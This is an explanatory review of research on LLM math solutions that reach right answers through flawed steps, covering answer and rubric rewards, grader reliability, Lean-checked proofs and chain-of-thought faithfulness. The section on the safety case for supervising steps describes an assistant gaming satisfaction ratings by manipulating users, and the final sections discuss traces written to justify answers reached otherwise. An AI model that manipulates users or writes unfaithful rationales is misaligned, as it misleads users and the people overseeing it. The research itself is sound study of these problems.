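In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on about 9,000 problems. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then read its solutions to 170 problems from four benchmarks, including MATH and AIME. They sorted the false positives into six types.

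| Type of false positive | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | 21 | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule for all *n* |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writes the correct *x* = 1003 after several confused steps |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral |
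| Errors that do not affect the answer | 15 | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

More than half of these solutions (73 of 131) neglect a condition, assume something unproven or generalize from a few cases. Such solutions may contain no false statement. DeepMind's raters were looking for incorrect steps in grade-school arithmetic and would have had little reason to mark these gaps, so the rates from the two studies are not comparable. In the human-labelled set, 152 of the model's 403 solutions with correct answers (38%) were false positives.

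Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps come from memory. A model that saw a problem and its answer during its original training might recall the answer without being able to derive it. To test this, they made the model answer without any steps and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems with miracle steps, the figure was 83%, compared with 63% for the other types of false positive.

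AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model clearly had some information about the answer before it wrote any steps, but not necessarily from memory. It may have done part of the calculation internally, or used features of the problem to narrow the range. For a problem whose answer is 809, its candidates included 808, 809 and 810, but also 404 and 1,518. Mang and colleagues described the link to memorization as correlational. Repeating the test on problems written after the model's training would help distinguish recall from calculation.

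The same paper reports results for four leading models of September 2025 on 32 questions, chosen because the small Qwen model sometimes answered them correctly but never with sound reasoning. People found false positives in 4 of 29 correct solutions from GPT-5 (14%), 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 (42%) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (48%). These rates are weak evidence of how often the models reasoned badly in general, because questions chosen this way are likely to have tempting shortcuts.

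Each model also gave only one solution per question, so even GPT-5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 31%. Some of the failures were gaps in rigour. GPT-5 ignored the possibility that a denominator was zero in one solution, and on another question all four models overlooked some possible orders of four points on a line. The annotators noted that o4-mini often left out steps, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its rate.

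### Rewarding the whole solution

Mang and colleagues proposed replacing the reward for a correct final answer with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. A small reward model learned to apply the rubrics, and its scores became the reward.

The new reward raised the number of AIME problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts. Gemini's count of miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but its count of errors that do not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attributed the rise to longer solutions, which have more places for small mistakes.

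Two solutions to the same problem illustrate the change. In the problem, a process reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up two units and reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six repetitions the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The answer-trained model counted each of the three movements as a full repetition, so it undid only two repetitions instead of six. Its answer was still right, because every two repetitions return a point to where it started. The rubric-trained model found this pattern and used it correctly, but miscalculated one point while checking its answer. Both solutions count as false positives, although only the answer-trained model was right by luck.

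The benefit appears smaller in the human labels than in the headline figures. Among solutions with correct answers, 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained model were false positives (33%), compared with 38% for the answer-trained model. Chance could explain that difference. The rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions, 304 compared with 251, mostly because it got more answers right.

The counts by type also exclude false positives that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. The new reward could not have caught these cases, so excluding them makes the reward look more effective.

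Gemini wrote the marking schemes, produced the scores that trained the reward model and judged the results, which is a reason for caution. Checks against human labels are partly reassuring, because Gemini caught 295 of the 304 false positives that people had found and treated the two models about equally. But people had passed 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged, so its verified scores are too low for both models.

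Mang and colleagues compared two rewards rather than a model before and after training on answers. Their experiment, like the main DeepMind comparison, therefore shows that another method can do better than answer rewards, but not that answer rewards make a model's reasoning worse than it was before training.

### The argument that answer rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compared models before and after training. Models trained with answer rewards are more accurate than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often catch up on pass@k when *k* is large. Wen and colleagues argued that this happens because pass@k overrates the base models by counting correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. Another explanation is that training teaches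 no new reasoning and only makes the model more likely to produce good solutions it could already reach.

CoT-Pass@K, an alternative to pass@k, uses the same formula but counts a sample only if both its final answer and its reasoning trace are correct. Suppose four of ten samples have the right answer, but only one of those four also has correct reasoning. Pass@2 is then 0.67, while CoT-Pass@2 is 0.20.

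Wen and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument about GRPO. A solution's "advantage" is how far its reward is above or below the average for the group of solutions to the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Let *p* be the probability that a trace is correct, α the probability that a correct trace ends in the right answer, and β the probability that a flawed trace does. β is the chance of a lucky answer, written as *g* in the earlier formula. In a large group, the expected advantages are

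$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for a correct trace},\qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for a flawed trace}.$$

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so answer rewards should make correct traces more common even though the program never reads them. Wen and colleagues called the assumption that α is greater than β "logical coherence". It is plausible for most mathematics problems, where sound reasoning is much more likely than luck to produce the right answer.

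However, the theorem describes the average flawed solution, and most flawed solutions fail. A flawed solution that reaches the right answer receives the same reward as a sound one. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound and always succeed, 10% use a shortcut that works nine times in ten, and the other 70% always fail. Flawed solutions then succeed only about 11% of the time (β ≈ 0.11), so the theorem's assumption holds easily. The expected advantage is +1.56 for sound solutions, +1.34 for the shortcut and −0.64 for the rest. Training would therefore make the shortcut more common too.

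A reward for right answers would favour a shortcut that always works, such as Minerva's false rule for arcsines, as much as sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that logical coherence can fail, and that training might then strengthen a model's false beliefs that happen to produce right answers.

The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained with answer rewards. The judge was an eight-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and it checked each trace several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every value of K up to 1,024. The difference was clearest on the 2025 problems, which were released after the base model's training data was collected.

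The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model could already solve most problems within a few attempts. It did not appear on the undergraduate science problems from the Minerva paper. Wen and colleagues thought this was because the training set contained only mathematics with whole-number answers.

They also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers that had correct traces, which is one minus the false positive rate. This gives the before-and-after measurement that the DeepMind study lacked. The share rose from the first training steps and kept rising, though slowly, on both easy and hard training questions. After 180 training steps, the model answered nearly all the easy questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

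That result shows how both papers can be right. If training with answer rewards cut a model's false positive rate from 60% to 38%, its reasoning would have improved, but more than a third of its correct answers would still come from flawed reasoning. Once nearly every answer is correct, answer rewards can do little more to improve the reasoning, because sound and flawed solutions receive the same reward. Rewards based on the steps could still distinguish between them.

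### Tests in 2026

The evidence from Wen and colleagues depends on a judge that can recognize flawed reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested that judge and two larger ones. They used a program to insert errors at known places in 720 solutions that had correct answers. One edit changed a number in the middle of the solution but not the final answer. Another changed only the final answer, and a third replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number throughout. The table shows how often each judge accepted the edited solutions.

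| Judge | Unedited | Number changed mid-solution | Final answer changed | Wrong answer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 8B model, as used by Wen and colleagues | 90% | 92% | 71% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% | 34% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% | 18% | 25% |

Changing the number had no effect on any of the judges. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning caused a drop of only three to eight points. The two larger judges often rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the rest of the solution agreed with it. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning matched the answer.

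The test may be somewhat harsh, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered numbers, and a judge might reasonably treat an isolated wrong digit as a slip. The original judge also accepted wrong answers. This does not directly affect CoT-Pass@K, which applies only to solutions with right answers, but it suggests that the judge was not following the mathematics closely.

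The audit weakens the case made by Wen and colleagues but doesn't overturn it. They had checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and found many base-model solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Judges also rejected far more solutions from older models than from newer ones. Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the correct-answer solutions from the Qwen2.5 generation and 95% of those from newer models. Pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. The judges were responding to some difference between the generations, but the audit doesn't show whether that difference was in the soundness of the reasoning or in the way the solutions were written.

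Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, repeated part of the DeepMind comparison and included the untrained model. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. They measured how valid the traces were on 45 questions.

| Reward | Test accuracy | Valid traces |
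|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

The traces scored worse with answer training, at 40% compared with 56%, but the difference is only about seven questions and could be due to chance. The measure also includes solutions with wrong answers, so it is not a false positive rate.

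The step reward did even worse. Palandye and colleagues wrote in their abstract that it produced more valid steps than the answer reward, but their measurements of whole traces suggest the opposite. The model trained on steps alone wrote long solutions that repeated themselves or strayed from the problem. Supervising steps helps only if the reward measures whether they are sound, and this reward counted matching calculations without checking whether the solution was coherent, so a contradictory trace could score well.

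Answer rewards have also done better than imitation in at least one setting. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) compares the two on questions about probabilities in causal models. With seven-billion-parameter models, answer rewards generally reduced derivation, copying and arithmetic mistakes more than fine-tuning on written reasoning did, with the largest advantage in derivation. This is the reverse of the DeepMind result, although the tasks are different and a language model classified the mistakes.

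The effect may depend on whether a model can already find some sound solutions. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models with GRPO and tracked the problems each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Some of these problems became much easier for the model during training. On others, its success rate stayed below 10% even though it sometimes reached the right answer and was rewarded for it. The two groups were roughly the same size.

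GPT-5-mini then graded the reasoning in solutions with correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 5. On the problems that a half-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve, its scores rose substantially early in training. On the other problems, its scores started lower, and for many they stayed low. One of these problems asked for the volume of the region where |*x* + *y* + *z*| + |*x* + *y* − *z*| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. The model also got 32, but it did so by describing the region as a square with an area of 256 and dividing that area by 8 for no valid reason.

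Rewarding solutions that reached the right answer by luck more often did not help. Chen and colleagues gave every problem in a training batch one successful solution for every seven failures, and the gap between the two groups remained. The model did not learn a reliable method from the lucky solutions, even for the same problem. With longer training, the success rate on some of these problems jumped, but accuracy on other problems fell at the same time, which suggests memorization.

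These results fit both the theoretical argument and its exceptions. The reward can make sound reasoning more common when some of a model's successful solutions already use it, but there is little sound reasoning to reinforce when nearly all of them are lucky. However, Chen and colleagues identified the unlearnable problems by their lack of improvement, so the groups are partly a product of how they were defined. They also used a language model to grade the reasoning, and the largest model they trained had only three billion parameters.

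A model may write better traces without having learned to recognize its mistakes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the gains from answer rewards to changes in what the model finally writes, not in how it internally represents arithmetic reasoning errors.

Rewarding correct answers may have no effect on a model's written steps if the model does not need them to reach the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that models could solve many of the tasks in ReasoningGym, a collection of reasoning problems, without writing any steps. Training on such tasks can raise accuracy without constraining the steps. On 17 tasks, a separate verifier was less able to recover the answer from the model's steps after training than before.

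## Grading the steps instead of the answer

In their comparison of training methods, Uesato and colleagues trained reward models to score solutions step by step and used the scores to choose which of a model's solutions to show. This cut the imitation model's trace error rate from 11.4% to 4.4%, even when the reward model had learned only from final answers.

### How the two reward models learned

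Both reward models were language models that read a solution and estimated the probability of the label "correct" after each step, but their labels came from different sources.

For the outcome-supervised reward model, the researchers sampled 96 solutions to each training problem. A program labelled every step of a solution correct if the final answer was right, and incorrect otherwise. For the process-supervised reward model, human raters marked the first major mistake in each solution. The steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it as incorrect.

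Suppose a solution has five steps and goes wrong at the fourth. A human grader marks the first three steps correct and the last two incorrect, whatever the final answer is. The program labels all five steps incorrect if the final answer is wrong, and all five correct if the answer comes out right by luck.

Human labels were expensive, so the raters marked only three solutions per problem, and only for problems that the imitation model had failed by majority vote. The researchers first asked them to rewrite the mistaken step as well, but stopped, partly because raters stuck too closely to the reference solution when the model was using a different valid method. After removing ambiguous problems and the work of raters who often disagreed with others, the team had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps. To make up for the small dataset, they started training the process-supervised model from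 the trained outcome-supervised model, so it learned from both kinds of label.

### Choosing among 96 solutions

The reward model gave a score to each of the 96 solutions that a model wrote per problem at test time. A program added up the scores of all the solutions that shared a final answer and picked the answer with the highest total:

$$f^*=\arg\max_f\sum_{i:\,f_i=f}s_i$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the final answer of solution *i* and *s*ᵢ is its score. The program then showed the highest-scoring solution with that answer. The table gives an example with six solutions to a problem whose answer is 18.

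| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 18 | 0.9, 0.4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 26 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Majority voting picks 20, while the weighted vote picks 18 and shows the solution that scored 0.9. Even when both methods pick the same answer, majority voting shows a random solution that reached it. The weighted vote shows the one with the best score, so it can replace a solution that was right by luck with one whose reasoning is sound.

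The next table shows the results on GSM8K. The ranges again show how far the two raters disagreed.

| Model | How it chose a solution | Trace error rate | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority voting | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) | 22.3% |
| Imitation | Outcome-supervised reward model | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) | 14.8% |
| Imitation | Process-supervised reward model | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) | 14.1% |
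| Answer-trained | Majority voting | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) | 23.5% |
| Answer-trained | Outcome-supervised reward model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) | 16.6% |
| Trained against the outcome-supervised reward model | Outcome-supervised reward model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then trained against the outcome-supervised reward model | Outcome-supervised reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) | 12.7% |

For the imitation model, the two reward models did about equally well. The gap between 4.4% and 3.5% could easily be chance with 200 problems per model, so the human labels added little beyond the answer labels. They did not help on harder problems either. On prealgebra problems from MATH, the imitation model got 67.6% wrong with majority voting, 67.7% with the process-supervised reward model and 65.4% with the outcome-supervised one.

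Reranking helped the answer-trained model less, leaving a trace error rate of 12.4%, possibly because the reward model learned from that model's own samples, which contained more lucky solutions labelled as correct.

The researchers then used the reward model during training. In each round, they fine-tuned the language model on its highest-scoring solution to each problem instead of on every solution with the right answer. Like the answer-trained model, this language model started from five worked examples and was given no other human solutions. Its trace error rate was 5.5%, close to that of the imitation model with reranking.

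This improvement depends on how one counts mistakes. The drop from 12.4% to 5.5% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the whole improvement is in traces where only one rater found a mistake. Both raters found one in 2.1% of the answer-trained model's traces, compared with 2.6% for the model trained against the reward model.

A model can also use the scores to decide when not to answer. When the imitation model declined the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its share of wrong final answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. This was about a fivefold reduction, compared with only threefold for the answer-trained model when it declined the same share. Uesato and colleagues suggested that fewer errors in the reasoning make the steps a better guide to whether the answer is right.

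### Why a model trained on answers checked the steps

The outcome-supervised reward model was trained to predict whether the final answer was right, but its predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than they matched labels based on the final answer (77%). The comparison covered 913 steps from 162 solutions.

Some of this gap is expected. In the five-step example with a wrong answer, the program labels the first three steps incorrect because of a later mistake. A reward model scores the third step without access to that mistake, so if it rates the step correct, its rating matches the human label but not the program's.

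The last step is a better test because the reward model then has the whole solution as input. At that step, the two labels differ only for false positives, which the program labelled correct and the raters labelled incorrect. Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model's scores still matched the human labels more often, so it must have scored more than half of the false positives as incorrect. However, the 162 solutions can have included only a limited number of false positives.

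The researchers suspected that recognizing a correct step is easier for a reward model than working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's. They cited the reranking results as support, because the trace error rate covers only solutions with correct answers, and a reward model that checked only the answer could not have reduced it.

They also warned that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. If wrong steps often led to right answers, a reward model trained on answer labels would learn to approve those steps. Even in mathematics, it is not always true that wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to grade-school problems often came with invalid traces, and more often on harder problems.

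Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with newer models in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their grader writes out its reasoning about a solution, labels each step, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only that final prediction. They tested the grader on ProcessBench, which measures whether it can find the first wrong step or recognize that there is none. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

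The model needed written reasoning to benefit much from training, which raised its score by 13.9 points with reasoning but by only 0.7 points in a version that gave only labels. Two earlier kinds of reward model, which learn step scores from answer labels without writing anything, scored 45.3 and 41.5, even with 197,000 training solutions. They did best on grade-school problems and worst on Olympiad-level ones, which suggests that DeepMind's finding was partly due to its easy problems.

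Fan and colleagues also derived a condition for when the method should work:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side measures how much the grader's written reasoning *Z* reveals about the true step labels *Y* beyond what the model had already represented (*R*) before writing. *D* is whether the solution is correct. The first term on the right is how uncertain *D* is before the grader writes anything. The second depends on the grader's error rate, *P*ₑ. The third is how uncertain *D* remains for someone who knows all the step labels.

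False positives, which are solutions with a wrong step but the right answer, increase the third term. If half of all solutions are flawed and 2% of those reach the right answer, the third term is at most 0.07 bits. If 20% do, it can be as high as 0.36 bits, while the first term can never exceed one bit. As flawed solutions reach the right answer more often, a grader has less information from which to learn about the steps.

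The experiments fit this account. On tasks where a model uses tools or talks to a customer, training improved accuracy at finding the first mistake by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. A model can fail these tasks by leaving something out, so checking the steps it took is less useful. One older Qwen model got steadily better at predicting outcomes, but its step labels improved at first and then got worse. Fan and colleagues thought it had learned a shortcut.

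### The safety case for supervising steps

Uesato and colleagues were also interested in systems that do more than arithmetic. In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, had argued in *The spectrum* that developers should supervise how a system does a task instead of the results it gets. According to the blog post *thoughts on process based supervision*, a later advocate credited the idea mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano, and a version of it is now called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

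One argument for grading steps is that some tasks, such as forecasts that run for decades, produce results too late to learn from. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, if developers can break a long task into short steps that people understand, they can train a model on people's judgements of each step.

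Uesato and colleagues also argued that a capable system will eventually learn to game any measure of results. A measure can only record whether things seem good, and at some point corrupting it may be easier than doing the job. They imagined an assistant trained on users' satisfaction ratings, which could gain by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action on its own, the assistant might still change what users want, but that later change would not raise the reward for the action that caused it.

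The outcome-supervised reward model lacks this protection, even though it had learned to check steps. If manipulation raised satisfaction ratings, a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to give manipulation high scores.

Supervising steps also requires someone who understands them. A program can measure the power use and area of a chip design, but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommended outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training on results almost always improves any single metric, and that vision and language research had already moved toward it.

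### More labels, or none

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to MATH problems and released them as PRM800K. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems, and process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision. DeepMind had earlier found almost no difference between the two methods in final-answer accuracy on GSM8K. OpenAI's harder problems and far larger number of labels could both explain the different results.

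In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from outcome labels requires at most polynomially more data than learning from step labels, provided the data covers the situations the trained model will encounter. The difference can still be large, because the error in their bound grows with the number of steps to the power 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A solution ten times as long could therefore need 1,000 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

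The theorem also assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards. A false positive has an unsound step but receives the full outcome reward, so step rewards that measure soundness cannot add up to that total. Jia and colleagues showed that a model can learn to achieve good outcomes from outcome rewards alone, but their result leaves open whether its steps will be sound.

### How a correct answer misleads a grader

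Graders can be tempted to skip the steps when the answer is correct. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied this in 20,964 student responses from Eedi, a mathematics teaching platform. Experts had found 343 responses with a correct answer and flawed reasoning. In one problem, (−8) − (−5), a student might subtract 5 from 8 and make the result negative because the problem contains negative numbers. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3.

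That problem and one about equivalent fractions, two of the 15 questions in the dataset, accounted for 71% of the 343 cases. In both, a common mistake happens to produce the right number. Imran and Bulathwela recommended that question writers check for this and change the values, which would make lucky answers less likely.

A small model fine-tuned on the platform's data caught 57% of the flawed responses in a test set of 61. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% when its prompt warned it about correct answers with flawed reasoning. Imran and Bulathwela calculated that Gemini would still raise about 4.3 false alarms for every real case. They appear to have applied its 6% false alarm rate to all other responses, including the 38% with wrong answers. Counting only correct answers with sound reasoning gives about 2.6, which is still a lot of work for a teacher.

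The same model also graded solutions from PRM800K that contained a reasoning error. It caught 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when the answer was right.

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether graders do better when they know the correct answer. Eight language models looked for errors in the 237 physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. The researchers told the models that the reference answer was certain, but warned them that a right answer does not imply sound reasoning. Balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% without the reference answer to 79.6% with it. This measure is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed.

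Almost all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the graders flagged 29.9 percentage points more of them. On the 24 solutions that had an error but a right answer, the graders flagged 8.3 points fewer, with a 95% interval from 19.6 fewer to 3.0 more. A program that only compared final answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on this dataset without flagging any of those 24 solutions.

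Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the graders false reference answers. When the false answer matched a solution's own wrong answer, flagging was 65.9 points lower than with the true reference and well below the level with no reference. In 177 cases, graders had located the first error exactly without a reference, but they passed 55% of those solutions when shown the false answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58.0 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the grader blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

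Stronger graders also missed more errors when given a false reference answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when it had no reference answer and 19% when it had a false one that matched the solution's answer. Reference answers can also be wrong by accident. Of the 99 exam questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

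The result for the 24 false positives is less certain. The lead author had to settle the label in 16 of them, and most of the errors were minor. Eight were in abandoned or repaired lines of reasoning, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that did not affect the answer. Only the other two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. Counting only those two as false positives lowers the rate from 16% to about 1% of the 154 correct answers.

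### Proofs have no answer to check

A proof has no final number for a program to check, so a grader has to judge the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then marked them valid. The team trained a grader on proofs that mathematicians scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and rewarded it for predicting those scores.

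The grader could also reach the right score for the wrong reason, because it earned full reward for giving a flawed proof the correct low score even if the flaw it described did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and included the result in the grader's reward. The average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 and its scores were no less accurate, although the quality ratings came from the second model itself.

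The trained grader then supplied the reward for a model that had to write proofs and assess its own work. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and honesty of the self-assessment made up 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof could earn 0.24 by correctly explaining why the proof failed, but it earned nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect.

For the hardest problems, the system kept improving its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it had gone through 16 rounds. Mathematicians who graded the proofs judged that the system had completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. These scores are better evidence of sound reasoning than benchmark accuracy is, because people read the proofs.

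Automatic proof graders still make mistakes. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a grader whose marks correlated at 0.87 with those of human experts across 170 models. It sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unconventional solutions, so its developers recommended using it alongside human graders. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gave at least some credit to proofs that rested on a false claim, because it treated the claim as merely unjustified. It also overrated polished arguments, such as a proof that used an elaborate system of heights for paths but omitted the required check that the paths do not cross.

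### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof avoids these problems. The author writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. An accepted proof therefore cannot reach the right conclusion through a wrong step. However, the formal statement may still differ in meaning from the original problem, and most mathematical writing is not formal.

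*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label proof steps written in ordinary prose. A language model wrote each proof as a series of sentences, each paired with a formal step, without seeing Lean's output. If Lean rejected a step, that sentence and all later ones were labeled incorrect. A second model discarded cases where only the formal syntax had failed. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human raters.

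Lean was more reliable when it accepted a proof than when it rejected one. A correct sentence can fail because the model translated it badly into Lean. In a check of 99 proofs before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed one of the 52 that Lean had accepted, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the types of failure that came mostly from the formal language, but in the two largest categories they kept, Claude still considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound.

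The labels were useful despite these errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one on the new Lean labels and one on the human labels in PRM800K. On a test of Olympiad proofs, where guessing would score 50%, the Lean copy scored 66.4% and the other 57.0%. On ProcessBench, the copy trained on human labels did better, scoring 83.0 against 74.9. Four leading commercial models scored between 80.7% and 85.4% on the Olympiad proofs without special training.

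## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A proof that Lean accepts is correct, but it does not show how the model found it. Neither does a worked solution to a word problem. Zelikman and colleagues, using a definition from earlier work on language models, call a reasoning trace faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A trace can be correct or faithful without being both.

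| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | The model adds 29 and 57 digit by digit and uses each written digit to reach 86. | The model recalls 86, then writes out the digits and the carry to justify it. |
| Wrong reasoning | The model adds two arcsines by a false rule and gets 0.09 from it. | The model already favours Sunday and writes a calculation that does not lead there. |

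Predicting how a model will handle other problems requires knowing whether its solution is faithful, though checking that the solution is valid does not. If Minerva used the false arcsine rule, it would get the first factor wrong when asked for that alone, and a teacher could predict this from its one line of working. If a model recalls the answer 86 and then writes out the carrying steps correctly, its trace suggests an ability to add that it may not have.

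### What a false positive can reveal

When the answer follows from the wrong steps, those steps may accurately describe how the model reached it. In the bread problem, the model wrote that Sam had sold 65 crates, subtracted 65 from 120 and answered 55. There is no sign in the text that the answer came from anywhere else.

In the cactus problem, Sunday does not follow from the steps, so the answer came from chance, memory or a calculation that Minerva did not write down. Only one of Minerva's 256 sampled solutions ended in the right answer. If memory or a hidden calculation had made Sunday probable from the start, more solutions should have reached it. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, although Sunday could have become probable partway through this one solution.

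In the boat problem, the model wrote 1.6 litres and then answered 16. DeepMind's raters, however, read only solutions whose answers had won a vote over 96 samples, so the model probably gave 16 too often for a lucky slip to be a good explanation. The miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found in 2025 also look like more than luck, because their model often ranked the correct answers to those problems among its most likely guesses before it had written any steps.

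*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful trace. In post-hoc reasoning, the model writes steps to justify an answer it has already reached. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. The cactus solution is probably a spurious chain, but it would be post-hoc reasoning if Minerva had reached the answer, Sunday, before writing the steps.

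### What researchers concluded in 2022

Zelikman and colleagues wrote that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure that rationales reflect a model's internal processing. They worried about a model that picks an answer because of a bias and then writes an unbiased rationale for it.

An example from Zelikman and colleagues shows how hard it would be to notice that the written steps had not produced the answer. Asked where a woman might store her sunglasses, the model wrote that sunglasses are stored in purses and answered "purse". The researchers found it encouraging that the rationale did not mention gender, but the word "woman" could still have influenced the answer. To find out, one would have to change "woman" to "man" and see whether the answer changed.

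STaR without hints beat a model trained to answer directly on both CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, which is evidence that the rationales helped. The average scores do not show which answers needed a rationale. On CommonsenseQA, the direct model got 87% as many questions right as STaR did, so most of STaR's correct answers there may not have needed one. On GSM8K it got only 57% as many right, which suggests that written steps mattered more in mathematics.

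Lewkowycz and colleagues left open whether Minerva's mistakes had cancelled out or the model had ignored them. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that, except in strictly modular systems, a trace need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. They thought this caution applied especially where a model might deceive people. Their trace error rates therefore measure the quality of the text, and a model could lower its rate by writing better explanations for answers it reaches in some other way. Uesato and colleagues still saw value in written steps, because people can judge ordinary language but cannot directly judge activations.

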